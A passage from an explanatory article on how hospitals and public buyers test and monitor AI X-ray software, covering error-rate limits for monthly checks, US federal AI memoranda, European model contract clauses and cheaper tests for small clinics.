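The error limit needs to be high enough that bad luck rarely triggers it. If the software still misses a finding in about 0.3% of cleared X-rays, as in the trial, a monthly sample of 100 would reach the limit of three errors less than once in 200 months. If the rate rose to 3%, the check would have about a 58% chance of stopping the software each month, so the hospital would probably notice within two months. A smaller rise, to 1%, could go unnoticed for a year or more, so the hospital should also add up the results over several months.

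A hospital will struggle to use its right to switch the software off if it has dismissed the radiologists who used to do the work, because it would have about 55 more X-rays to read each day. It should keep enough staff to read them, or arrange for another reading service, and subtract the cost from the software's savings.

### Rules for public buyers

Some public buyers already have to ask for terms like these. In April 2025 the White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21 told US federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, monitor it afterwards and stop using it if it doesn't meet the minimum requirements. The memorandum would probably cover a federal veterans' hospital that bought the X-ray software. If an agency can't examine the model itself, it can query the system and check the outputs, or send test data to the vendor and get the results back. Querying the system gives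 better evidence, because a vendor that runs the test could correct the answers by hand.

The second memorandum, M-25-22, covers purchasing. In it, the office told agencies to avoid dependence on a single vendor and to have vendors notify them before adding new AI features. Another memorandum, M-26-04, gave agencies until March 2026 to update their rules for buying large language models, including what documentation to request from vendors.

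In Europe, a group of public buyers supported by the European Commission published revised model contract clauses in March 2025, with a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. The clauses are voluntary. None of these documents sets a sample size or a maximum error rate, so an agency could follow them and still accept a weak test.

### Buyers who can't run a full test

A small clinic may not have 630 suitable X-rays or anyone to reread them. It can still run a test that would expose a very bad product. If the software makes errors in 10% of the cases it clears, 30 cases will include at least one error about 96% of the time:

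1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 0.96

Thirty cases without an error would not show that the software is good, since the true error rate could still be nearly 10%, but the test takes only an hour or two.

Ten clinics can run the full trial together if each contributes 63 randomly chosen cases. The result applies to the group's patients as a whole, so a clinic with unusual patients or an old X-ray machine should check some of its own cases separately. Clinics can also ask a larger hospital for its results, if the hospital's contract allows it to share them.

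If none of this is possible, the clinic can ask the company for its table of right and wrong answers, the threshold and the terms of any outside test. It can sign a contract for a few months instead of several years. It can also use the software only to decide which X-rays a radiologist reads first. If the software missed a finding, a radiologist would still read the X-ray, but later.
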